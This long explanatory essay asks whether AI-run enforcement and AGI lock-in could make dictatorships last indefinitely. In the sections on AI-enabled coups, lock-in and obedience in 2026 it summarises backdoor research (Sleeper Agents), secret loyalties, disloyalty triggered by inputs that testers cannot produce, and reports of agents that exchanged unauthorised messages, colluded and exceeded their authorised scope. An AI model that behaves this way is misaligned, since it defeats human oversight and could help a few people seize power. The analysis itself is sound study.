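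Refusal spread through Romania's army within hours of the minister's death, which soldiers heard about on the radio or from comrades. China's leaders kept Xu's refusal out of the news and drew on troops from distant provinces, and no general mutiny followed. Rulers can evidently limit the spread of refusal without machines. They can also use several separate forces, which many dictators do anyway so that each can guard against the others.

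A ruler could copy this with machines by buying ten units each of two systems with unrelated software. If each system has an independent 5 per cent chance of a fault, there is a 0.25 per cent chance that both fail and a 9.5 per cent chance that exactly one does, which would leave him with half his force. He would also have to worry about two sets of engineers.

Machines that share software can all fail at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing doctors' surgeries on several continents. The company withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but technicians spent days repairing many of the machines by hand. A police force of machines that all received the same updates could obey every order and still be disabled by a single defective one.

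Engineers can at least look for such faults in advance, and a repair that works on one copy works on all of them, whereas nobody can test beforehand whether a regiment will shoot. But machines are hard to test for the event that matters most, a nationwide uprising, because the engineers have never seen one and the public will not take part in a trial run.

### How much of the work still needs people

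No government has come close to replacing its police with machines. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei describes how China's surveillance uses an enormous number of people. Extrapolating from scattered local records, he estimates that about 1 per cent of the population inform for the police in some capacity, though many contribute very little. That would be more than ten million people, and about the same proportion as the Stasi's informers in East Germany. Cameras can detect when a dissident leaves home, but police officers and neighbourhood officials still visit the people on their watch lists, question them, and keep them at home or take them on enforced holidays around sensitive dates.

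Automation has gone furthest in handling data, although Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer people. Chinese cities have also tested patrol robots, but these mostly record video, broadcast announcements and call human officers.

Weapons have advanced faster than police robots. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that its drones and ground robots had captured Russian soldiers without infantry. Human operators steered the machines from a safe distance. Some drones can follow a target by themselves at the end of a flight, when jamming has cut the link to the operator. A government willing to use such weapons on its own citizens would already need far fewer people to do the killing.

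Killing people is much easier to automate than governing them. To make an arrest, a machine has to climb the stairs, tell the wanted woman from her sister, get her into a vehicle without seriously injuring her, and deliver her to a prison that feeds her. All of this is possible in principle, but an army of armed drones can't do it. A ruler with that army and no police could respond to an insulting poster only by killing people or by doing nothing. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) makes a related point about wars between states, citing General Matthew Ridgway's warning in the 1950s that trying to win from the air and sea could leave a void of control on the ground that only large numbers of foot soldiers could fill. A government at home starts with courts, tax offices and identity cards that an invader lacks, but it too has to control streets as well as destroy targets.

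Even so, partial replacement could matter a great deal, because it lets the ruler be more selective about whom he employs. Suppose that only one police officer in 50 would willingly fire on a peaceful crowd. A force of 50,000 would then contain 1,000 such officers. If machines let 1,000 officers do the work of 50,000, the ruler could dismiss everyone else and pay those 1,000 extremely well. However, he would first have to identify them, and the officers who might hesitate would also claim to be reliable.

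Soldiers and police have families, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this restrains governments in two ways. If a ruler badly harms the part of the population his forces come from, those forces might overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also ignore a minor offence or decline an order. The public benefits from both restraints without having to do anything. If the ruler only has to keep 1,000 well-paid officers and their families happy, he can treat everybody else much worse.

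These restraints provide only limited protection. Rulers have long recruited guards from minorities, foreigners or their own home region because such guards feel less sympathy for the crowd. McMahon and Slantchev mention Saddam Hussein, who filled Iraq's security forces with fellow Sunni Arabs. Romania's soldiers fired on crowds in two cities before they changed sides.

### Who gives the machines their orders

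When machines do the work of soldiers, the power to refuse passes to the people who control the machines, including the developers who train the system, the technicians who install updates, and the officials who hold the passwords. There are far fewer of them than there were soldiers, and they can change what the machines do as well as refuse to take part.

Coups have always required the cooperation of many people, or at least their inaction. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three developments that could remove this requirement. Leaders could replace staff who are loyal to the law with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state. And a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves, using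 it to plan and to develop weapons while everyone else had something weaker.

The first of these is what would attract a dictator, and the secret loyalties are the danger. A developer might train a military system to behave perfectly in every test and exercise, but to obey a different person when it receives a particular phrase. Researchers have already produced a harmless version of this. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes language models trained to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses when told that it was 2024. The standard methods for making models safe failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, Anthropic researchers could detect it fairly easily from the models' internal activity, so a careful ruler would have some defence. But those researchers knew what they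 were looking for, and nobody had designed the models to defeat that kind of inspection.

A dictator would also need someone to carry out the inspection. If he can't read the code himself, he has to trust one group of engineers to check on another, which leaves him with the same problem he had with generals. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, frames this as a question of who controls the people who control the AI.

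Outsiders are unlikely to check these AI systems for the ruler, or for anyone else. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* observes that even in democracies, the companies that supply AI often cannot see how governments use it, since contracts may forbid them to keep any data, and legislatures lack the access and expertise. It adds that a perfectly obedient system can still be disastrous if the person it obeys is staging a coup.

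A government that imports its police software risks having a foreign supplier lock it remotely. Farm machinery has been disabled in a similar way. In 2022 Russian troops stole tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, in Ukraine, and drove or shipped some of them as far as Chechnya. When they tried to start the machines, they found that somebody had locked them remotely. Carvalho explores, but does not predict, an extreme scenario in which a few AI companies could harm whole countries by denying them access to systems they depend on.

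Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of the technology they adopt. Veitch argues from legal theory and gives little evidence about actual dictatorships, some of which have treated their technology companies harshly. In November 2020, days after the businessman Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators, they halted the stock market flotation of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months. A state can do this to a supplier within its borders as long as it still controls its police. This becomes harder if the supplier also runs the police, and a small country that buys its system from abroad cannot arrest the people who supply it.

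Replacing human enforcers with machines could make a ruler less secure while making the public's silence more stable. When a regiment refuses to shoot, protesters learn that protest has become safer, and more people join them. They may learn nothing when an engineer hands the security system to a new ruler, because the cameras, watch lists and drones keep working. The new ruler also has the same reasons as the old one to keep people quiet.

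A cautious ruler would try to protect himself against his own technicians. He could require several officials to approve any software change, buy from competing suppliers, and keep human guards at the computer buildings, but all of these measures bring back people who can refuse or conspire. He could also have the system reject any order that would help to depose him, a self-serving version of a safeguard that Davidson and colleagues recommend for constitutional governments. But AI systems already sometimes act beyond their orders, so he could not be certain that it would comply. His engineers would also have to specify in advance whose orders the system should accept when he is ill, missing or dead.

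## How long dictatorships last and what ends them

A dictatorship can outlive its dictator. Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, hoping to bring down his secular government. Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over within days and ruled in much the same way for almost thirty years. After the Shah of Iran fled in 1979, by contrast, clerics arrested most of his senior officials who were still in the country, and ambitious Iranians had to rise through the clergy or the Revolutionary Guards instead of the Shah's court.

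*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, defines a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. By this definition, Egypt changed its leader, while Iran changed its regime. The paper dates the beginnings and ends of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was only eight years for military regimes, where officers rule together and restrain one another, and for personalist regimes, where neither the army nor a party can restrain the leader. Ruling parties and royal families lasted much longer. In an average year about 13 per cent of military regimes fell, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies.

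Dictators lasted about seven years on average before they were ousted, and about half the time the regime survived. When a regime fell, another autocracy replaced it more often than a democracy did. By one common measure, a typical stretch of unbroken undemocratic rule lasted 28 years, twice as long as the typical regime. Not all populations under undemocratic rule are silent, but a population could evidently stay silent through several changes of regime.

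### When the dictator dies

Dictatorships usually survive the death of a dictator in office, at least in the short term. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports on a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases the regime was still intact a year later, compared with 43 per cent after other kinds of exit, such as coups and civil wars. However, 80,000 Hours lists failed successions, along with war and internal resistance, among the things that have ended totalitarian regimes.

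The comparison exaggerates how safe a ruler's natural death is for a regime, because coups and civil wars tend to happen to regimes that are already in trouble. Still, 87 per cent is high. Officials around a dying ruler could lose their money, and perhaps their lives, if the regime fell, so they have good reason to agree on a successor. Good Authority, a political science website, gives Uzbekistan as a typical case. When Islam Karimov died in 2016 after 25 years as president, the constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over, but the prime minister did so instead, with little other disruption.

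Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, found that a regime crisis is especially likely after the death of a dictator who had concentrated great power in his own hands. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that personalist rulers who have been in power for 20 years mostly die in office, and that their regimes usually survive. Both can be true, since a regime can go through a crisis and recover.

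One year is also a short time to judge a succession. Three Soviet leaders, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, died in office between November 1982 and March 1985. A year after each death, the Communist Party was still firmly in charge. But Chernenko's successor was Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than seven years after he took over. A smooth succession can still bring down a regime if the new leader has different ideas about how to run it.

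### Who removes dictators

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some means other than a natural death or a constitutional procedure such as an election. The manner of their fall was clear in 303 cases.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
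| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders include ministers, party officials and soldiers. If the causes worked independently, a perfectly silent public would have prevented only the uprisings and the cases of public pressure, which make up 62 of the 303, or about a fifth.

But the causes overlap. Svolik attributes the fall of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu to a popular uprising, but the uprising succeeded only after the army stopped shooting. In other countries, insiders removed a ruler because crowds had convinced them that he could not stay in power. Svolik acknowledges that in classic accounts of democratisation, elites often abandon a regime after public pressure. Silence would therefore also prevent some coups, so a fifth is probably too low an estimate.

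Protests also account for a growing share of the regimes that fall. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests ended 16 per cent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only 9 per cent and protests 23 per cent. Elections ended about as many as protests did, and several of those elections took place amid mass protests. The later period contains only about 40 collapses, so its percentages are based on few cases, but they suggest that a silent public matters more to a ruler now than during the Cold War.

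A ruler who wants to stay in power still has good reason to watch his colleagues more closely than the public. Svolik explains that no court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, so they can protect their share of power only by threatening to replace him. Surveillance would make it harder for them to plot. But secrecy within the elite is also dangerous, because allies who cannot tell what the dictator is planning may move against him over a misunderstanding. Svolik argues that regular meetings under formal rules, like those of China's Politburo Standing Committee, reduce this risk by letting the allies see whether he is keeping his side of the bargain. If surveillance makes ministers too frightened to talk to one another, a coup may become harder to organise, but they may also be more tempted to attempt one.

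Some dictators, including Joseph Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, became so dominant that their allies could no longer credibly threaten them. Stalin lost power to a stroke, Saddam to a foreign invasion and Gaddafi to an uprising. Geddes and colleagues found that concentrating power in one man makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led regimes end sooner. Surveillance that helped a party leader dominate his colleagues might therefore lengthen his own rule while shortening the party's.

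### What a lower risk is worth

The following arithmetic is an illustration. If a regime has the same chance p of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. It has even odds of surviving for

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) years.

A yearly risk of 4 per cent is a reasonable starting point, because Frantz and colleagues found an average of 3.8 per cent between 2001 and 2017.

| Change in the risk | Yearly risk of collapse | Even odds of surviving |
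|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 17 years |
| Cut by a fifth | 3.2% | 21 years |
| Cut by nine-tenths | 0.4% | 173 years |
| Only foreign intervention remains | about 0.2% | about 330 years |
| Cut by more than 98 per cent | 0.07% | 1,000 years |

If Svolik's shares for leaders also applied to regimes and the causes were separate, silencing the public would cut the risk by roughly a fifth and gain the regime four years. Halving the risk roughly doubles the time a regime lasts, so the gains become large only when hardly any risk is left. The fourth row uses Svolik's 5 per cent for foreign intervention and assumes that the ruler has eliminated every threat at home. His regime would still probably not last a thousand years unless he also removed the threat from neighbouring countries.

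Real risks vary from year to year, and a regime that faces a bad harvest and trouble with its creditors and generals at the same time is in much more danger than the average suggests. The average is still useful for judging how remarkable a long-lived regime is. North Korea's regime turned 78 in 2026. If 280 regimes had all begun at least 78 years ago, each with a 4 per cent risk of falling every year, about 12 of them would reach that age by luck alone.

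### Digital repression and survival

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright tested whether dictatorships that repress people digitally last longer. They built a single score from experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and providing state-controlled social media. They compared the scores with regime collapses between 2001 and 2017, adjusting for income, the type of regime, the state's technical capacity and how much people used the internet for news or politics.

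Regimes with higher scores were less likely to fall. A score one point higher, slightly more than the standard deviation, was associated with a yearly risk of falling about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7 per cent. Taken at face value, this would mean that a regime had even odds of lasting about 29 years instead of about 18. However, the result was not statistically significant when the researchers used two other standard methods.

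Another possible explanation is that regimes that are already strong buy more of these tools. A government with plenty of money and a disciplined security service can afford to filter the internet, and would probably have lasted anyway. Frantz and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened when the same regime increased its digital repression. The estimated effect on its risk of collapse was close to zero and not statistically significant.

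This does not show that the tools are useless. A government may step up repression because it is already in danger, which would hide any benefit. The researchers also found that when a regime's score rose by one point, its chance of facing a protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points from an average of 58 per cent, a reduction of about a tenth at most. Protests ended only 23 per cent of the regimes that fell, so reducing the protests that topple regimes by a tenth would lower the yearly risk of collapse by less than 0.1 percentage points. The study's 41 collapses are too few to detect an effect that small.

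By the same calculation, preventing protests could explain only a small part of the larger figure, the 1.3-point difference between regimes, unless digital repression is much better at stopping the rare protests that threaten a government than at stopping protests in general. Digital repression might also help prevent coups, but the study does not test this. Protesters overthrew Tunisia's government in 2011 even though it had one of the highest scores in the data.

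The data also end before governments had today's AI. More countries now use digital tools for repression. Joshi reports that 91 countries had above-average levels of digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021, and that levels rose even in the United States and Italy. As the tools spread, researchers will find it harder to estimate how long comparable regimes last without them.

### North Korea and the Soviet Union

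The Soviet Union began to loosen its control of speech in 1986, under Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness. In the spring of 1989 state television broadcast live sessions of a new parliament in which deputies criticised the leadership. Tens of millions of people watched, and each could assume that everyone else was watching too. That August, well over a million Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians joined hands in a chain across their three republics to protest against the secret Nazi-Soviet agreement of 1939, which had led to their annexation. Moscow had long denied that the agreement existed. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, after 74 years of communist rule.

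North Korea never loosened its control in this way, and it has already outlasted the Soviet Union. It also survived a crisis in the 1990s that was far more serious than leaks in its phone software. It lost most of its Soviet aid around 1991, its founder Kim Il Sung died in 1994, and the famine of the following years killed at least several hundred thousand people and perhaps more than two million. As far as outsiders know, no mass uprising followed.

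The Soviet Union's collapse and North Korea's survival are the best historical evidence that silencing people helps a dictatorship last. The theory of thresholds offers a simple explanation: Soviet citizens discovered how many others shared their grievances, while hungry North Koreans could not. But the two countries also differed in many ways besides what people could say.

The Soviet economy had been stagnating for years when the price of oil, its main source of foreign currency, roughly halved in 1986. Gorbachev relaxed censorship partly because he wanted the press to expose officials who obstructed his economic reforms, so economic trouble contributed to the loosening as well as to the discontent. He also introduced competitive elections, and he used force against protesters only intermittently. The country consisted of 15 republics with their own governments, which gave ambitious local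 politicians an alternative base of power when Moscow weakened. Political insiders finally ended the union. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, and its failure discredited the central government. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union.

North Korea's leaders had advantages that Gorbachev did not. China kept sending them food and fuel, and other countries, including the United States and South Korea, sent food during the famine. People survived by trading in informal markets that officials increasingly tolerated. Some of the most desperate crossed into China, which left fewer people to protest at home, though China sent many back. Minefields and soldiers sealed the southern border. Since 2006 the country has also had nuclear weapons, which make a foreign invasion much less likely.

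North Korea's elite had reasons to stay loyal. West Germany had just absorbed its poorer neighbour, East Germany, and officials in Pyongyang could imagine South Korea doing the same to them. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death immediately after losing power, against 37 per cent of those in party regimes, so rulers like the Kims have little reason to negotiate an exit. The family also managed two successions from father to son. Kim Jong Il had decades to prepare, while his son Kim Jong Un had only a few years and had his powerful uncle executed two years after taking over.

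A wider comparison supports the same conclusion but has similar problems. Of the 16 communist states that Geddes and colleagues counted in 1988, five soon ceased to exist, one descended into warlordism, and five became democracies. Communist governments still rule the other five: China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea. None of these governments loosened controls on political speech as much as Gorbachev did, but other differences could also explain their survival. Unlike several Eastern European governments, they had not relied on Soviet troops to stay in power, and China and Vietnam went on to make their people much richer.

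Loosening controls on speech probably had a large effect on when the Soviet Union fell and how quickly. It is less clear that the country would have lasted if Gorbachev had kept suppressing speech, though North Korea shows that a government can survive economic ruin if it has a patron and an elite with nowhere else to go.

### Rulers who prefer to be popular

Many recent dictators try to convince people that they are good at their job, and hide whatever repression they use, rather than terrify the whole population into silence. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call them informational autocrats, and contrast them with Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who publicised their brutality to deter opposition. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) documents a decline in violence by recent autocracies and greater efforts to conceal it.

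*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a ruler whose competence the public cannot observe directly. People judge it by their living standards, state propaganda, and what a well-informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can spend money on propaganda, on censoring the media, on buying off the elite, or on police to put down an uprising.

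Censorship helps an incompetent ruler only if people underestimate how much of it there is. Suppose that half of all rulers are competent and that a free press would always expose the others. Readers who believe their press is free will take its lack of criticism as proof that their ruler is competent. If they know that every incompetent ruler silences the press, they learn nothing from its lack of criticism and still think he has a one in two chance of being competent.

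A ruler like this wants people to talk freely about almost everything and to praise him sincerely, so a visibly frightened public does not help him. He needs to silence only the few who know how badly he is doing, and he may be able to pay them to keep quiet rather than censor them. *How Modern Dictators Survive*, which presents an earlier version of Guriev and Treisman's model, finds that buying off the elite and censoring the media are substitutes, and that each works better when combined with propaganda. A ruler's reputation could improve even while living standards fell.

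Economic shocks threaten rulers who rely on popularity more than those who rely on fear. Incompetent rulers survive in this model only if the shocks are not too large, since people notice for themselves when they have become much poorer. Viktor Orbán of Hungary is a recent example of a popular ruler who lost public support. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz had listed his government among the informational autocracies in 2021. Joshi reports that revelations of corruption, and new ways to communicate outside the state-controlled media, later helped voters remove him. However, Hungary had kept elections that he could lose, and many political scientists would not call it a dictatorship.

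The shift away from terror may also be less complete than it looks, because rulers can hide repression, as in the model of Russia by Titova and colleagues. Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, it also tended to increase torture and political killings, perhaps because it could now identify its opponents. Violence could still have declined over the long term across all dictatorships, but this finding makes it hard to argue that digital tools have replaced brutality. Karpa and colleagues see modern China as combining sophisticated censorship of most people with targeted repression of a few.

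A ruler who depends on popularity might therefore gain more from a machine that quietly finds and removes the most damaging facts than from one that silences everybody. He would need it most when the economy was failing. In the version of Guriev and Treisman's model where the ruler relies on censorship, he devotes a larger share of his spending to censorship and propaganda in hard times. But the AI censor in Eddie Yang's experiment was least accurate during a crisis.

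## If the machine itself ruled

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether twentieth-century totalitarian governments were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. If they were just unlucky, he warned in a 2005 preview on the economics website Econlib, future dictators might learn from their mistakes and rule indefinitely.

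Caplan thought the main weakness of totalitarian regimes was succession. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Both regimes survived the leader's death, as most do, but the heirs were less willing to rule as he had. Caplan blamed this partly on the existence of freer countries. A totalitarian state that shuts itself off falls behind its rivals, but one that lets its future leaders see how other people live may demoralise them. Mikhail Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and later wrote that he had wondered why people at home lived worse. But Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, and the penalties for distributing foreign dramas still rose under his rule.

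Caplan therefore worried most about any technology that solved the succession problem, and about movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison. On Econlib (2008) he repeated his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours quotes the rest of the passage, where the estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decrease and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. Caplan admitted that this was guesswork, but his estimates differ so widely because his case depends heavily on there being no rivals.

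### The case for a million years

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers rule by software instead of by a human heir. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The argument doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence, though the paper allows that AI with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop than AGI itself. It claims only that such an institution is feasible, and says little about whether anyone would build one.

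The institution first has to preserve its goals. A written constitution cannot settle questions that its drafters never thought of, so Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) proposes storing a whole mind, such as an AI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Digital copies need not degrade, and the simplest protection against errors is to keep several and use the majority value for each digit. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong for about one digit in 80 million.

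The same method protects calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs roughly twice as many machines as one of a million. The institution can keep copies on different continents in case an accident destroys every copy in one building. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Finnveden conceded that error correction cannot recover data from a hard drive that has lost its magnetism, but a working institution could keep moving its data to new drives.

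The institution also needs AI that acts on the stored goals. Getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend is known as the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think that a secure regime would face an easier version of it than today's companies do. The regime would need only AI of roughly human ability, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. It could also accept an AI whose values were only close to its own, since the alternative is to trust every future generation of human heirs.

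Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from disrupting it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with unchallenged military and economic power, and they consider assigning one AI to watch each person all day. They estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power probably similar to that of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the whole world produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slowest rate, the surveillance would cost about a sixth of today's world output after twenty years. At the fastest, it would cost about 2 per cent after ten. They think a ruler could manage with far less surveillance.

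They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure that AI could acquire the intended goals and keep them. They are most confident that a regime could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because one willing to stagnate could avoid most situations that might change its values. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they would put the chance that this is feasible at 20 per cent or more.

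### What ended earlier governments

No government has lasted anything like a million years, which seems to count against all this. Finnveden and colleagues reply that four causes explain much of the past instability, and that AGI or a world government could remove each of them.

Foreign intervention can be an invasion, like the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, or just contact. Japan had almost given up guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign powers. The paper claims only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it, so it rules out foreign intervention largely by assumption.

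A software ruler would not age or die, and no assassin could reach all its copies. It is unclear how much difference this would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. That is plausible, because so many dictators lose power to members of their own regime before they die of old age. Immortality would matter much more to a ruler who had already eliminated the other dangers.

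New technologies and ways of living can also change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. These changes would stop once people had invented every important technology. They might stop much earlier if the regime were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak group to overtake it. But that lead might not be enough, because new ideas can also win over those who already have power. Protestantism converted some of Europe's princes, who had armies, so it did not have to defeat them all. A machine regime would likewise need to make sure that no new idea could convert its machines.

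Loyal machines would also replace the soldiers and officials whose help an internal rebellion usually needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that this would make it easier for leaders to keep the same values in place. If the machine itself ruled, conspirators would not even have a technician to bribe. A popular uprising without inside help would face overwhelming force. All of this depends on the machines remaining loyal.

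### Keeping the same goals

A perfectly preserved instruction can still be ambiguous. For example, a founder might tell the machine to keep the Party in power. If the Party split into two equal halves two centuries later, each claiming to be the real one, the instruction would not determine which half the machine should support.

Finnveden and colleagues would put the question to the stored mind. The institution could start many fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them discuss the answer. It would suspect that a mind's values had drifted if its conclusions plainly contradicted the original goal or depended on which argument it heard first. It would also be suspicious if a less informed copy, given a fair summary of those conclusions, was sure they broke a rule it had never wanted broken. If the copies still could not agree, the institution could choose a safe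 but not ideal option and avoid such questions in future.

Asking a less informed copy has a drawback, because learning can look like disloyalty to someone who has not learned the same things. If an AI from the spring of 1958 fully supported the Great Leap Forward, and a later copy that had seen the real harvest recommended ending the campaign, the earlier copy might well conclude that the later one had become a "rightist". A regime that trusted the earlier copy would preserve its founder's mistakes along with his values. Some founders would accept that, but a big enough mistake could bring the regime down.

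A related objection is that a system may change its values as it learns. Human values are a mix of habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that AGI may be similar. The institution could protect an AI's goals if they were kept in a separate file, but today's language models have no such file. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that also encode what they know about grammar and geography.

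The proposed remedy is to limit how much experience any one system accumulates. The institution would often reset its AI to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. Systems that needed long experience, such as those doing research, would be supervised by copies that had less experience and could veto anything dangerous. In the extreme case, the institution could ban philosophy and new technology so that its machines were never exposed to an idea that was new to them.

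Tests can also miss disloyalty. Multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. An AI could therefore behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular number. It could check them instantly, but its testers could never have found them to use in a trial. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI whenever it meets an input that testers could not have generated, and inspecting its internal workings for hidden intentions. They think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay for the research could develop AGI that inspectors could understand well. Much of the argument depends on this judgement about future research.

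Majority voting corrects random errors very well, but identical copies share faults, so nine copies with the same misconception will all vote for it. Giving them different evidence helps only if the misconception came from the evidence.

### Obedience in 2026

Recent AI systems have not been reliably obedient. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had exchanged messages without authorisation and acted together. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

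The first incident matters for the plan to have AI systems supervise one another. A supervisor is useful only if it does not join in the misconduct it is meant to catch, and these agents cooperated in ways that nobody had approved. Both reports concern models from a leading company that has strong commercial reasons to make them obey.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about what a regime could eventually build. They do not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, let alone that they aimed to rule people. OpenAI was also competing with other companies, whereas the imagined regime could spend decades on a slow, limited system that its engineers understood. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish between what people could achieve with enough time and what they will achieve before they hand over power, and somebody seizing power in a hurry might not have decades to spend.

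In both cases, people outside the system noticed the problem and could act on it. But if copies of a machine that no human can overrule began to cooperate in some unintended way, only other copies could stop them.

Finnveden and colleagues think that failure to solve the alignment problem could end with AI ruling in pursuit of goals that nobody intended, but they do not examine how stable that rule would be. Such an AI might face its own alignment problem, since it would need methods that its makers had failed to find to keep its copies and successors loyal.

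### Rivals, disasters and long odds

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky regards lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. He accepts that technology could end ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, and much of the disorder that limits governments today, but he sees no particular reason why it would end competition between societies. Governments made of software could still attack or threaten one another, and the most aggressive and hard-working might gradually displace the rest.

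Competition would also rule out the safest way of preserving values, which is to ban research so that the machines never meet new ideas. A regime that did this would fall behind a rival that did not. Caplan describes the same dilemma for a regime whose heir sees too much of the outside world.

Karnofsky suggests several ways competition might end. The first country to automate scientific research could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries and overpower everyone else. The great powers could divide up territory and agree to leave one another alone, or defence could turn out to be much easier than attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how two countries might make such an agreement hold by restricting their automated armies to obey a treaty, in a way each side could verify. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his reasoning about lock-in.

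A regime without rivals might still decay. The economist Robin Hanson, whose criticism Karnofsky was answering, has suggested that a world government could rot like old software and old companies, which become harder to change as layers of adaptation build up. A newer competitor can replace a company that has rotted, but a world government would have no competitors. Resetting the machines would remove some of these layers, along with whatever the regime had learned from its recent problems.

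Natural disasters seem a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the chance that one will destroy civilisation in a given century. At that rate, a civilisation has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. Machines should survive such disasters better than people, because they do not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power while volcanic dust blocked the sun.

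Even if every part of the argument is plausible, the parts may not all be true. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that technology will make permanent rule possible in roughly the next century at 25 per cent, the chance that somebody then tries it at 25 per cent, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 5 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. To have a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years, a ruler who succeeded would have to keep the yearly risk of collapse to about 1 in 1.4 million.

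Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that a regime need not be so secure from the start. It could make itself safe for a few decades, use that time to become safe for a few centuries, and continue from there. Karnofsky adds that a society open to change can lock itself in at any later date but cannot then go back. Over a long enough time, he expects this to favour lock-in. But the asymmetry holds only if lock-in is permanent. If regimes that looked locked in still broke down once in a thousand years, societies would keep moving into and out of lock-in.

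### Whether a machine would need silence

Everything said about how a machine ruler would treat speech is conjecture. Finnveden and colleagues, who address the question most directly, think it would have much less need to control ideas than a human dictator, because people who could not threaten it could say what they liked. It would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping into space to start one there.

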